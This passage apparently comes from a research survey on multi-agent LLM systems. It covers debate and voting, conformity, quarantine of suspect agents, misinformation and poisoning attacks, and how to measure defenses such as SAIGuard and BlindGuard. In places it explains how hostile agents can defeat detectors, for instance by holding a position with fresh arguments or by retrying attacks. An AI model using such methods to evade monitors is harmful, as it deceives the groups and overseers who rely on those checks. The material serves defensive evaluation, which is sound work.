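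The table compares it with simpler rules. The last column gives the change from majority voting in percentage points.

| Method | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o as judge of the whole debate | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |
| Minority Sentinel without GPT-4o's ratings | 32 | 7 | +1.43 |

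The judge restored more correct minority answers than the classifier did, but most of its reversals were wrong. He et al. attribute these errors to blind spots that the judge shares with the debating models. The classifier relies mainly on how the agents behaved, so it depends less on another model's knowledge.

The classifier needs a few hundred split votes with known answers for training, and the patterns may differ between tasks. On school mathematics, it rescued 11 of 16 correct minorities and made no wrong reversals. On one set of common-sense questions, where the minority was right in 47% of splits, it rescued only 3 of 54. He and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored, which probably inflates the gain. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, also chosen this way, the gain was 1.08 points.

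None of the agents in these tests was hostile. An attacker could easily hold its position and keep bringing new arguments, which the classifier treats as signs of a correct minority. Even without an attacker, an honest but mistaken minority did this in six of the nine wrong reversals.

### How one round of discussion removes disagreement

Minority Sentinel can act only if the vote is still split after the debate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) found that a single round of discussion can remove nearly all disagreement. Seven models from seven providers judged whether each of 600 pieces of code was correct, and extensive tests determined the right answers. The models first judged alone. In each of three further rounds, they saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and judged again.

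On the 291 pieces of code with usable verdicts in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion. The majority's accuracy went from 91.8% to 92.4%, a difference of two pieces of code. Of the verdicts that changed in that round, 96.3% moved toward the majority the models had been shown.

The remaining errors were harder to find after the discussion. Before it, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one model disagreed on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and no model disagreed on any of them. A builder who checked only the code the models disagreed on could have found two thirds of the errors before the discussion and none afterward.

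Discussion also undermines the common practice of giving an outside check one vote. Suppose a test result replaces one of seven verdicts. In a 4–3 vote, replacing a verdict on the majority side can reverse the decision. In a 5–2 vote, the replacement can only narrow the margin to 4–3, so the decision stands. However reliable the check is, replacing one vote can change only decisions with a one-vote margin.

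Shu replaced the models' verdicts, one at a time, with the result of running a fifth of the tests, which gave 2,037 replacements per round. Eight replacements changed the majority's decision before the discussion, and none did after it. All eight changes were for the better, but they involved only two pieces of code.

A check that can overrule the vote avoids this limit, but it has to be more reliable than the vote. The published figures imply that when the partial tests could overrule any decision made after discussion, they made one correct change and two wrong ones.

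### What made the models agree

To find out why the models converged, Shu repeated the first discussion round with less information. The table covers the 280 pieces of code usable in every version. The last two percentages follow from the published differences.

| What the models received | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Only the code, on the first look | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
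| A request to look again, with no peers | 83.6% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts, with reasons | 93.9% |

Agents reviewing their own verdicts without seeing their peers' produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity, so social pressure can't be the main cause. Even private self-review can therefore erase disagreement that a checker could have used. Peers mostly influenced the direction of the changes. When the peer verdicts were random, 89.5% of the changes still went toward the displayed majority. Adding peers' real reasons to their real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points.

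These findings come mainly from easy cases. Shu permanently dropped a piece of code once any model gave a reply without a readable verdict, which removed 277 of the 600 pieces in the first discussion round. Of the dropped pieces, 31.1% had a one-vote margin in the initial vote, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The initial majority was right on 70.8% of the dropped pieces and 92.0% of the rest.

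One model contributed to 256 of the 277 losses, but leaving it out kept only 298 pieces of code through all the rounds, hardly more than before. Unanimity among the other six models still rose from 55.4% to 95.3%, so that model didn't cause the convergence. How discussion affects the most disputed cases remains largely unknown.

Discussion can still help. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave groups of agents logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie or may do either. On puzzles with four characters, individual agents' accuracy rose from 35.33% to 77.11%. But agents that started a round in a wrong majority corrected themselves only 3.6% to 34.4% of the time, with stronger models at the upper end. Although correct dissenters seldom persuaded the majority, these corrections were more strongly linked to a good final result than any other change.

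### What remains after an agent gives in

An agent that joins the majority may still carry traces of its earlier answer. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, gave four open models questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model must first identify the country as Spain and then answer Madrid. After a model answered correctly, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

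At that moment, Ni and Zou looked for the middle step in the model's activations. They turned the activations into a ranking of possible words. The score is how often the middle step ranked in the top 100, minus how often an unrelated place or institution did. A score of zero means the middle step ranked there no more often than the unrelated one. The scores in the table are for agents that gave in.

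| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score, visible | Score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

So the models could state the majority's answer while still representing the premise of the correct one. Ni and Zou stress that a represented premise is not a belief, and that a low score doesn't show the model has abandoned the premise. Artificially strengthening the middle step sometimes restored the original answer in the two Qwen models, but not in the other two.

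Reading answers from the models' activations doesn't improve voting, either. When copies of each model debated freely, these answers were no more accurate in the first round than the ones the models stated. The method would also require access to every model's internals. A simpler option is to keep an agent's first answer in its view, which helped three of the four models resist giving in, though Llama gave in more often.

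### A procedure for protecting dissenters

For the bridge briefing, these findings suggest the following order:

1. Each agent answers privately. Software stores the answer and its evidence before the agent sees any other answer or receives a request to reconsider.
2. A fact-checking agent looks up disputed and important claims before the discussion starts.
3. If the dispute continues, a judge compares the evidence for each answer without counting its supporters.
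4. If a detector flags an agent, software quarantines it. The agent's messages no longer reach the others, but the system keeps them with their provenance.
5. The agent can appeal by submitting evidence that someone else can check. If the evidence holds up, the system restores both the agent and its claim.

Shu's experiment supports the first two steps, although the direct comparison of early and late checks depends on two pieces of code. The initial votes on all 600 pieces provide broader evidence. The majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 decisions made by a one-vote margin and on 85.5% of the rest. Checking only those 98 would have covered about a third of the errors with about a sixth of the checks needed to review all 600. Some unanimous answers need checking too, because agents that share a bad source can agree from the start.

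Stored first answers can also count toward the final decision. *Free-MAD* (2025) scores answers from all rounds rather than only the final votes. It treats a change of answer as a sign that the agent has found a better one, and gives less weight to changes in later rounds. In Shu's test, however, nearly all changes came in the first round and followed the majority. *Free-MAD* doesn't ask its agents to reach consensus, which may make their changes more informative.

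The third step has been tested on problems with written reasoning. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) merge the agents' solutions into a tree that splits where their reasoning differs. At each split, an auditor model trained on pairs of right and wrong branches compares the next few steps of each branch and picks the better-supported one. The table shows how often the auditor and an ordinary model judge chose the right answer to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (AMC).

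| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 89.60% | 6.70% | 83.33% | 72.73% |
| Auditor | 97.28% | 65.35% | 91.67% | 81.82% |

From these figures, the auditor beats a majority vote if the minority is right in more than about 4% of such cases on GSM8K and 9% on AMC. It can't help when no agent has the right answer. It is also less suited to a disputed date such as 1937, because someone has to open the register to check the date, whereas the auditor can check a mathematical step by reading it.

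Less evidence supports quarantine. Luo and colleagues describe the usual responses to a suspicious agent, which are to discard or rewrite its messages. Either response can remove a correct claim from the discussion if the detector has flagged the wrong agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining material and recording its lineage before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence of what happened.

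*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) specifies how to review an agent before quarantining it. A monitoring program first marks the agent as under review and gives a reason. A coordinator then compares this alert with others, may question the agent, and either quarantines it or returns it to normal. The paper does not test whether this review protects correct dissenters.

The closest test of an appeal based on evidence comes from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), which studies agents falsely accused of mistakes. One rule required agents to have new, independently checkable evidence before undoing work that had already passed verification. With this rule, all seven of the paper's measures of false confessions and resulting damage fell by more than half. However, the test didn't involve a quarantined agent trying to rejoin a group.

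An appeal heard by the other agents could do harm. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), four agents chose chess moves together. Warning them about a possible imposter when there was none lowered their median final advantage from about two pawns to half a pawn. Honest agents began to accuse each other and sometimes themselves.

When an outside detector reported that no agent looked suspicious, the share of correct dissenters that joined the majority rose from 30.8% to 84.6%. These percentages could come from as few as 13 dissenters in each setting. Some agents took the report to mean that their teammates were competent, although it covered only their honesty.

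Silent removal worked much better. With an imposter in every game, the group's median result went from nearly three pawns behind to more than two and a half ahead when the detector expelled suspects without telling the others. The detector removed only one honest agent in 20 games. This is evidence against a lengthy appeal, but the main comparison didn't test silent removal in games without an imposter, where every removal would be a mistake. The chess group could also manage without one honest member, but the bridge briefing might not.

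It therefore seems best to quarantine the agent quietly and send its appeal to a checker outside the discussion. The reader could submit the register entry for 1937, and the checker could compare it with the register. The other agents would hear about the year only after the check, and they would get no verdict on the reader's honesty.

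## Measuring what a defense gains and costs

If every game in a test includes an imposter, as in the test of silent removal in the chess group, the test can't show how a defense affects a group in which no agent is at fault.

### Four sets of runs

A fair test runs the same tasks four times, with and without a planted fault and with and without the defense. Suppose a group's briefings are accurate this often:

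| | No planted fault | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90% | 60% |
| With the defense | 86% | 80% |

The fault lowers the score by 30 points, and the defense recovers 20 of them. When there is no fault, the defense lowers the score by 4 points. The gain and the loss cancel out if one run in six contains a fault, and if faults are rarer, the group does better without the defense. You can't see this tradeoff by testing only the cases in the right-hand column.

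For each run, the builder should record whether the final result is right, which agents adopted the false claim, and whether the run was a safe completion. The builder should also record how many sound agents or true claims the defense rejected, and how many tokens and seconds the run took. The builder should repeat the test with several random seeds, which change what the models write, and report how much the results vary.

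A test of a defense has to keep everything else the same, which is hard because the instructions and the speaking order also affect the results. When Becker and colleagues gave a single agent the instructions meant for a debate, Llama 3.3's accuracy on factual questions fell from 0.64 to 0.53 before any debate took place. Other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of disagreements when that agent spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. A test should therefore place the misinformed agent at a random position in the speaking order.

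Formatting can distort the results too. In one set of debates, the scoring program found no clear answer in 17% to 28% of GLM-4.7's final votes and counted them as wrong. A defense that only made the replies easier to parse would have seemed to improve accuracy.

### What each figure hides

A defense can change many verdicts without changing overall accuracy much. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a fact-checker that chooses its own searches with one that searches once. On 216 claims from FEVER, letting the checker choose its searches changed 20 verdicts from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong, using 8.6 model calls per claim. On a harder set, it changed 55 from wrong to right and 70 from right to wrong. Over all 714 claims, more than a fifth of the verdicts switched between right and wrong, but accuracy fell by only 1.5 points (95% interval −5.2 to +2.1).

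The number of adoptions per run is more useful than the adoption rate per disagreement, which can make a false claim look harmless. In debates on moral questions among GPT-OSS agents, an uninformed agent switched to the misinformed agent's answer in 20% of their disagreements, and to another uninformed agent's answer in 50%. But agents disagreed with the misinformed agent in 76% of pairs and with an uninformed one in only 7%. The misinformed agent therefore caused 0.30 switches per debate, compared with 0.03 for an uninformed agent.

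AGrail showed that a defense can keep the false claim out of results yet leave little that is usable. Even a count of safe completions can miss the removal of a true claim. Counting wrongly rejected agents or claims is also not enough by itself, because the count is zero for a defense that never acts.

The test rules can also hide false alarms. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tests its graph detector, XG-Guard, by always labeling the three highest-scoring agents as attackers, as the BlindGuard tests do. In a group without attackers, this rule would flag three sound agents every time.

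A reported standard deviation can be mistaken for the uncertainty in an average. Xie and colleagues report 40.0% ± 49.0 for one reduced version of their governance layer and treat the large variance as a reason for caution. But any yes-or-no outcome that averages 40% has a standard deviation of 49 points, so that figure doesn't measure how much the average would vary if the test were repeated. The published percentages are consistent with 90 runs, which would make the average uncertain by about 10 points either way.

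### Debate against separate answers

Becker and colleagues show why the choice of baseline matters. Their dataset, MINT, contains 10,278 misleading passages that a language model wrote for 1,142 questions on common sense, morality and facts. They tested the open models Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. For the debates, they used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as pointing to a wrong answer, so the results concern unusually effective misinformation.

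Such a passage lowered a single agent's accuracy on the moral questions by 0.57 to 0.81. When one of three debating agents read it, the group's accuracy after a vote fell by 0.06 to 0.18. This smaller drop does not necessarily mean that debate protects the group.

Becker and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote over three separate answers from each model, one of them written after reading the same misleading passage that one agent saw in the debate. The vote was more accurate than debate by 0.07 to 0.12 on the moral questions, and debate was not significantly better on the others. The two answers written without the passage usually outvoted the third, while discussion only gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade the others.

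Debate helped when most agents were misinformed. When two or three had read the false passage, debate under voting was up to 0.24 more accurate than separate answers for GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS. Llama 3.3 benefited less, and on common-sense questions its debates were 0.07 less accurate than its separate answers. When all three agents had read the false passage, debates were still 0.16 to 0.45 less accurate than a single uninformed answer.

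A debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the separate answers. A builder who expects one misinformed agent in three would therefore use roughly ten times as many tokens on a debate and get no better result.

### A warning and a late verifier

The defense that used the least computation in the study was a sentence telling every agent that any extra information might be wrong and that it should check before relying on it, which needs no additional model calls. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 0.18 under voting and up to 0.28 under consensus, where the last speaker's answer counts. The voting gains were clear in eight of nine combinations of model and task. With only one misinformed agent, the clear voting gains were 0.06 to 0.10, mostly on common-sense questions.

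A warning could also make agents reject true information. Under voting, changes in accuracy ranged from −0.06 to +0.03 when the passage was true or missing, and none was significant. These results don't rule out a loss of accuracy, since one of the intervals ran from −0.15 to +0.03.

Under consensus, the warning appeared to reduce GLM-4.7's accuracy on common-sense questions, by 0.07 when no agent had a passage and by 0.05 when all three had a true one. Both intervals exclude zero.

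Becker and colleagues calculate a net benefit by adding the effects on false and true passages, which treats the two as equally common, although most documents that agents read are presumably true. When all three GLM-4.7 agents had a false passage on a common-sense question, the warning produced a gain of 0.23 under consensus. Given the loss of 0.05 on true passages, the warning helps overall only if more than about 18% of passages are false.

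Becker and colleagues also tested a verifier, an additional model call that lists unsupported claims before the agents vote. It changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but did not reliably improve accuracy. On moral questions, it lowered accuracy by 0.07 for Llama 3.3 and by 0.08 for GLM-4.7. They point out that the verifier's report came after the agents had stated their solutions, so an earlier check might do better.

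Llama 3.3's loss is 0.07 when measured against a new vote without the report, and 0.03 when measured against the original vote. The new vote is the better baseline because asking agents again can by itself change their answers, as Shu found with code reviews.

### What an extra safe result costs

Xie and colleagues' token figures for their governance layer are averages over only the runs that ended safely. The fourth column of the table adds the failed runs, on the assumption that they used as many tokens as successful ones.

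| Method | Safe completions | Tokens, safe runs only | Tokens per safe result, all runs | Seconds, safe runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 12,749 | 39,800 | 91.8 |
| Low-intervention policy | 88% | 21,227 | 24,100 | 149.7 |
| Balanced policy | 91% | 30,844 | 33,900 | 179.6 |
| Strict policy | 93% | 57,610 | 61,900 | 217.9 |
| AGrail | 11% | 19,902 | 180,900 | 98.8 |
| Control-flow guard | 16% | 13,323 | 83,300 | 65.3 |

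Self-reflection has the lowest published token figure, but when failed runs are included, the low-intervention policy (the layer's fast mode) uses the fewest tokens of any method in the table. AGrail probably uses fewer than 180,900 tokens, because a run that it interrupts may use fewer tokens than one that finishes.

Per 100 runs, the fast mode uses 2.12 million tokens and produces 88 safe results, while the strict mode uses 5.76 million tokens and produces 93. The strict mode therefore uses 3.64 million more tokens to produce five more safe results, or about 728,000 tokens for each. It also takes about 68 seconds longer per run.

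The assumption about failed runs hardly affects this comparison. Each extra safe result takes about 698,000 tokens if failed runs used none, and about 757,000 if they used twice as many as successful runs. Rounding and chance affect the estimate more. With the unrounded percentages, the difference between the modes is 4.6 points, and each extra safe result takes about 787,000 tokens. The percentages are consistent with 1,080 runs per mode. If those runs were independent, the true figure could plausibly be between 500,000 and 1.7 million tokens.

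The balanced policy achieves much of the improvement with fewer tokens than the strict policy. Moving from the fast mode to the balanced policy takes about 300,000 more tokens per extra safe result, while moving from the balanced policy to the strict one takes about 1.9 million. These figures also depend on the group and the attack. On LangGraph, the balanced policy used about 87,000 more tokens per extra safe result with one kind of authoritative claim. With the other kind, it used more than twice as many tokens as the fast mode and produced no extra safe results.

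All these runs contained a planted false claim. If only 2% of real runs contain one and the others use as many tokens, the strict mode uses about 36 million tokens for each additional safe result, 50 times as many as in these runs.

### When a defense pays for itself

A defense is worth running if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it does plus its running cost. Five quantities enter the calculation besides the running cost *c* per run:

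- *q* is the share of runs in which a false claim would reach the result without the defense.
- *g* is the share of those runs in which the defense prevents this and still delivers a usable result.
- *H* is the harm from a false result.
- *r* is the share of the other runs in which the defense wrongly rejects a true claim.
- *L* is the loss when that happens.

The defense pays for itself if

*q g H* > (1 − *q*) *r L* + *c*.

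Solving for *q* gives the fault rate needed to break even:

*q* > (*r L* + *c*) / (*g H* + *r L*).

This leaves out true claims rejected in runs that also contain a false one, which are few when *q* is small.

Suppose 2% of runs contain a false claim, the defense stops 80% of those, and it wrongly rejects a true claim in 4% of the other runs. In separate tests by Xie and colleagues, the fast mode used about 14,000 more tokens per run than a group with no defense. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the extra tokens cost about $0.07 per run. The table applies the rule to an internal summary, where an error costs $5 to fix, and to the bridge briefing, where it costs $100,000.

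| | Internal summary | Bridge briefing, rejected claims reviewed | Bridge briefing, no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a false result | $5 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss from rejecting a true claim | $5 | $500 | $100,000 |
| Net gain per run | −$0.19 | $1,580 | −$2,320 |
| Fault rate needed to break even | 6.4% | 0.03% | 4.8% |

The defense costs more than it saves for the summary. For the briefing, the cost of tokens hardly matters, and the result depends on what happens to rejected claims. If a person reviews each one for $500, the defense is clearly worthwhile. If nobody reviews them, and losing the correct year does as much damage as using the wrong one, the defense makes the briefing worse on average, so high stakes alone don't justify a stricter filter.

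The hardest quantity to obtain is *r*, which a builder can estimate only from runs without a planted fault. The builder also has to estimate the fault rate *q* from their own work, because researchers choose its value in their tests.

### Why the published gains can't be ranked

The next table collects some of the gains reported for the defenses in earlier sections and for the warning.

| Defense | Fault | Models | Baseline | Gain | Running cost | Did the attacker adapt? |
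|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records, Cao and Dou | Claims changing in a chain | Small open models | Text only | Unchanged claims up from 31% to 96% | Not reported | No attacker |
| Warning, Becker and colleagues | False passages | Open models, 2024–2025 | Same debate without it | Accuracy up by as much as 0.18 under voting | No extra calls | No attacker |
| ARGUS, Li and colleagues | Planted false claim | Mostly GPT-4o generation | No defense | Task success up 4 to 11 points | 7.66 times the tokens, in a rival's test | No |
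| STAR, Luo and colleagues | Separate or cooperating faulty agents | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-Nano | No defense | Accuracy up 37 points | 2.03 times the tokens | To each other, not to the defense |
| Governance layer, fast mode, Xie and colleagues | Planted false claim | GPT-4o-mini in the layer | Self-reflection | Safe completions up from 32% to 88% | 21,227 tokens and 150 seconds | No |
| BlindGuard, Miao and colleagues | False answers, CSQA | GPT-4o-mini | No defense | Misbehaving agents down from 42% to 25% | About 6% more time | One simple disguise |
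| SAC, Lee and colleagues | False confidence | GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.6 Sol | Trust in reported confidence | Accuracy up 27 to 83 points | 91 calls, against 7 for a vote | No |

SAC would rank near the top of the table by gain, mainly because its baseline was so weak. It scored between 7 points worse and 6 points better than one strong agent working alone. Cao and Dou's records also show a large gain, but in faithful copying rather than truth. Most of the tests used models from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models may fall for different claims.

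Reporting gains as relative reductions adds to the confusion. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its defense lowers attack success by 67% compared with the best rival. The absolute difference is 11 points, from 16.5% with the rival to 5.4% with SAIGuard.

Tests that compare several methods under the same conditions are more informative. SAIGuard uses a graph network to estimate how an incoming message would affect the group, and blocks or regenerates suspicious messages before other agents act on them. Shi and colleagues compared it with earlier detectors in groups of eight agents facing three attacks at a time. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

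| Defense | Tool attack | Memory poisoning | Messages altered in transit | Average, including prompt attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 51.2% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| G-Safeguard | 18.1% | 39.7% | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| BlindGuard | 28.1% | 39.8% | 0.8% | 20.3% |
| XG-Guard | 17.5% | 39.0% | 0.5% | 16.5% |
| SAIGuard | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Whether G-Safeguard or BlindGuard performs better depends on the attack. Their results also differ from those in the BlindGuard paper, where tool attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against G-Safeguard and 14.8% against BlindGuard. Both papers used GPT-4o-mini and groups with three attackers, so similar setups can still produce different percentages.

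SAIGuard's large lead needs an independent test. Four of its seven authors also worked on BlindGuard, though none worked on G-Safeguard. SAIGuard can stop a planted message as it enters the group, while the other detectors must wait until an agent produces something suspicious. Part of the lead may come from intervening earlier rather than detecting attacks better. The comparisons in Luo et al. and INFA-Guard have a similar weakness, because each tests older defenses alongside its authors' own new one.

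Tests are also lacking against adaptive attackers, which react to what the defense does. Xie and colleagues exclude them. Miao and colleagues tried a disguise against BlindGuard, but it was one fixed instruction, so the attacker could not learn from failed attempts.

In a stronger test, the attacker would know how the defense works and could rewrite its message after each failure. Even without learning from failures, an attacker can succeed through repetition. If a defense stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will succeed. An attacker that learns between attempts should do better than that, so evaluators should report how often attackers have succeeded within one, ten and a hundred tries.
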